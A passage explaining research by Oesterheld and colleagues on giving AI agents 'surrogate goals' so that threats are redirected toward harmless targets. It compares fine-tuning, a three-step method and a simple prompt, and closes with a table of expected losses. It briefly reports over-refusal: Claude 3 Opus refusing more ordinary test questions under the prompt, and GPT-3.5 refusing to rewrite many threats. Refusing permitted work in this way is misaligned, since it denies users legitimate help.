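Fine-tuning came closest to making the model respond the same way to both kinds of threat. The three-step method did nearly as well, and the simple prompt did much worse. In the three-step method, the model that makes the decision is given only an ordinary threat, so it can't reason that burning money is harmless to its user.

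The researchers also wanted the agents to behave normally when nobody was threatening them, so they wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which an agent could stop money from burning, for instance in a fire. The three-step method changed the models' decisions least, by at most 1 to 5 percentage points depending on the model. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9 points. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5 points when models could reason before answering and by more than 10 when they couldn't. It also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on tests of general ability, apparently because the model refused more questions. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore favour the three-step method overall.

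These results come from older models, and GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that its results for the three-step method are unreliable. The agents could only give in or refuse, whereas a real agent might call the police or pay for its own advertisements. Most importantly, nobody played Alice, so the experiment shows that a model can treat the two kinds of threat alike, but not that people or other agents would switch to the harmless one.

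Alice will switch to threatening to burn the money only if she believes that Bob's agent cares about it. Once she has made that threat, Bob would like to tell his agent to ignore her. If she suspects that he can, she will threaten to run the advertisements instead. A surrogate goal therefore needs the same kind of proof as a spending limit. Even if she believes in the goal, she has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. Bob could give her a reason by making his agent slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats, but this could hurt him if she made an ordinary threat anyway.

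This table compares Bob's expected losses under the two policies, assuming that Alice carries out any threat that his agent rejects.

| | Alice believes in the policy | Alice doesn't believe in it |
|---|---|---|
| **No defence** | $640 | $640 |
| **Refusing every threat** | $0 | $1,000 |
| **Surrogate goal** | $240 | $640 |

Suppose Alice is as likely to believe in Bob's refusal policy as in his surrogate goal policy. Bob should choose refusal only if that probability is above 60 per cent. Below that, the surrogate goal is safer, although he still loses the market whenever his agent gives in.
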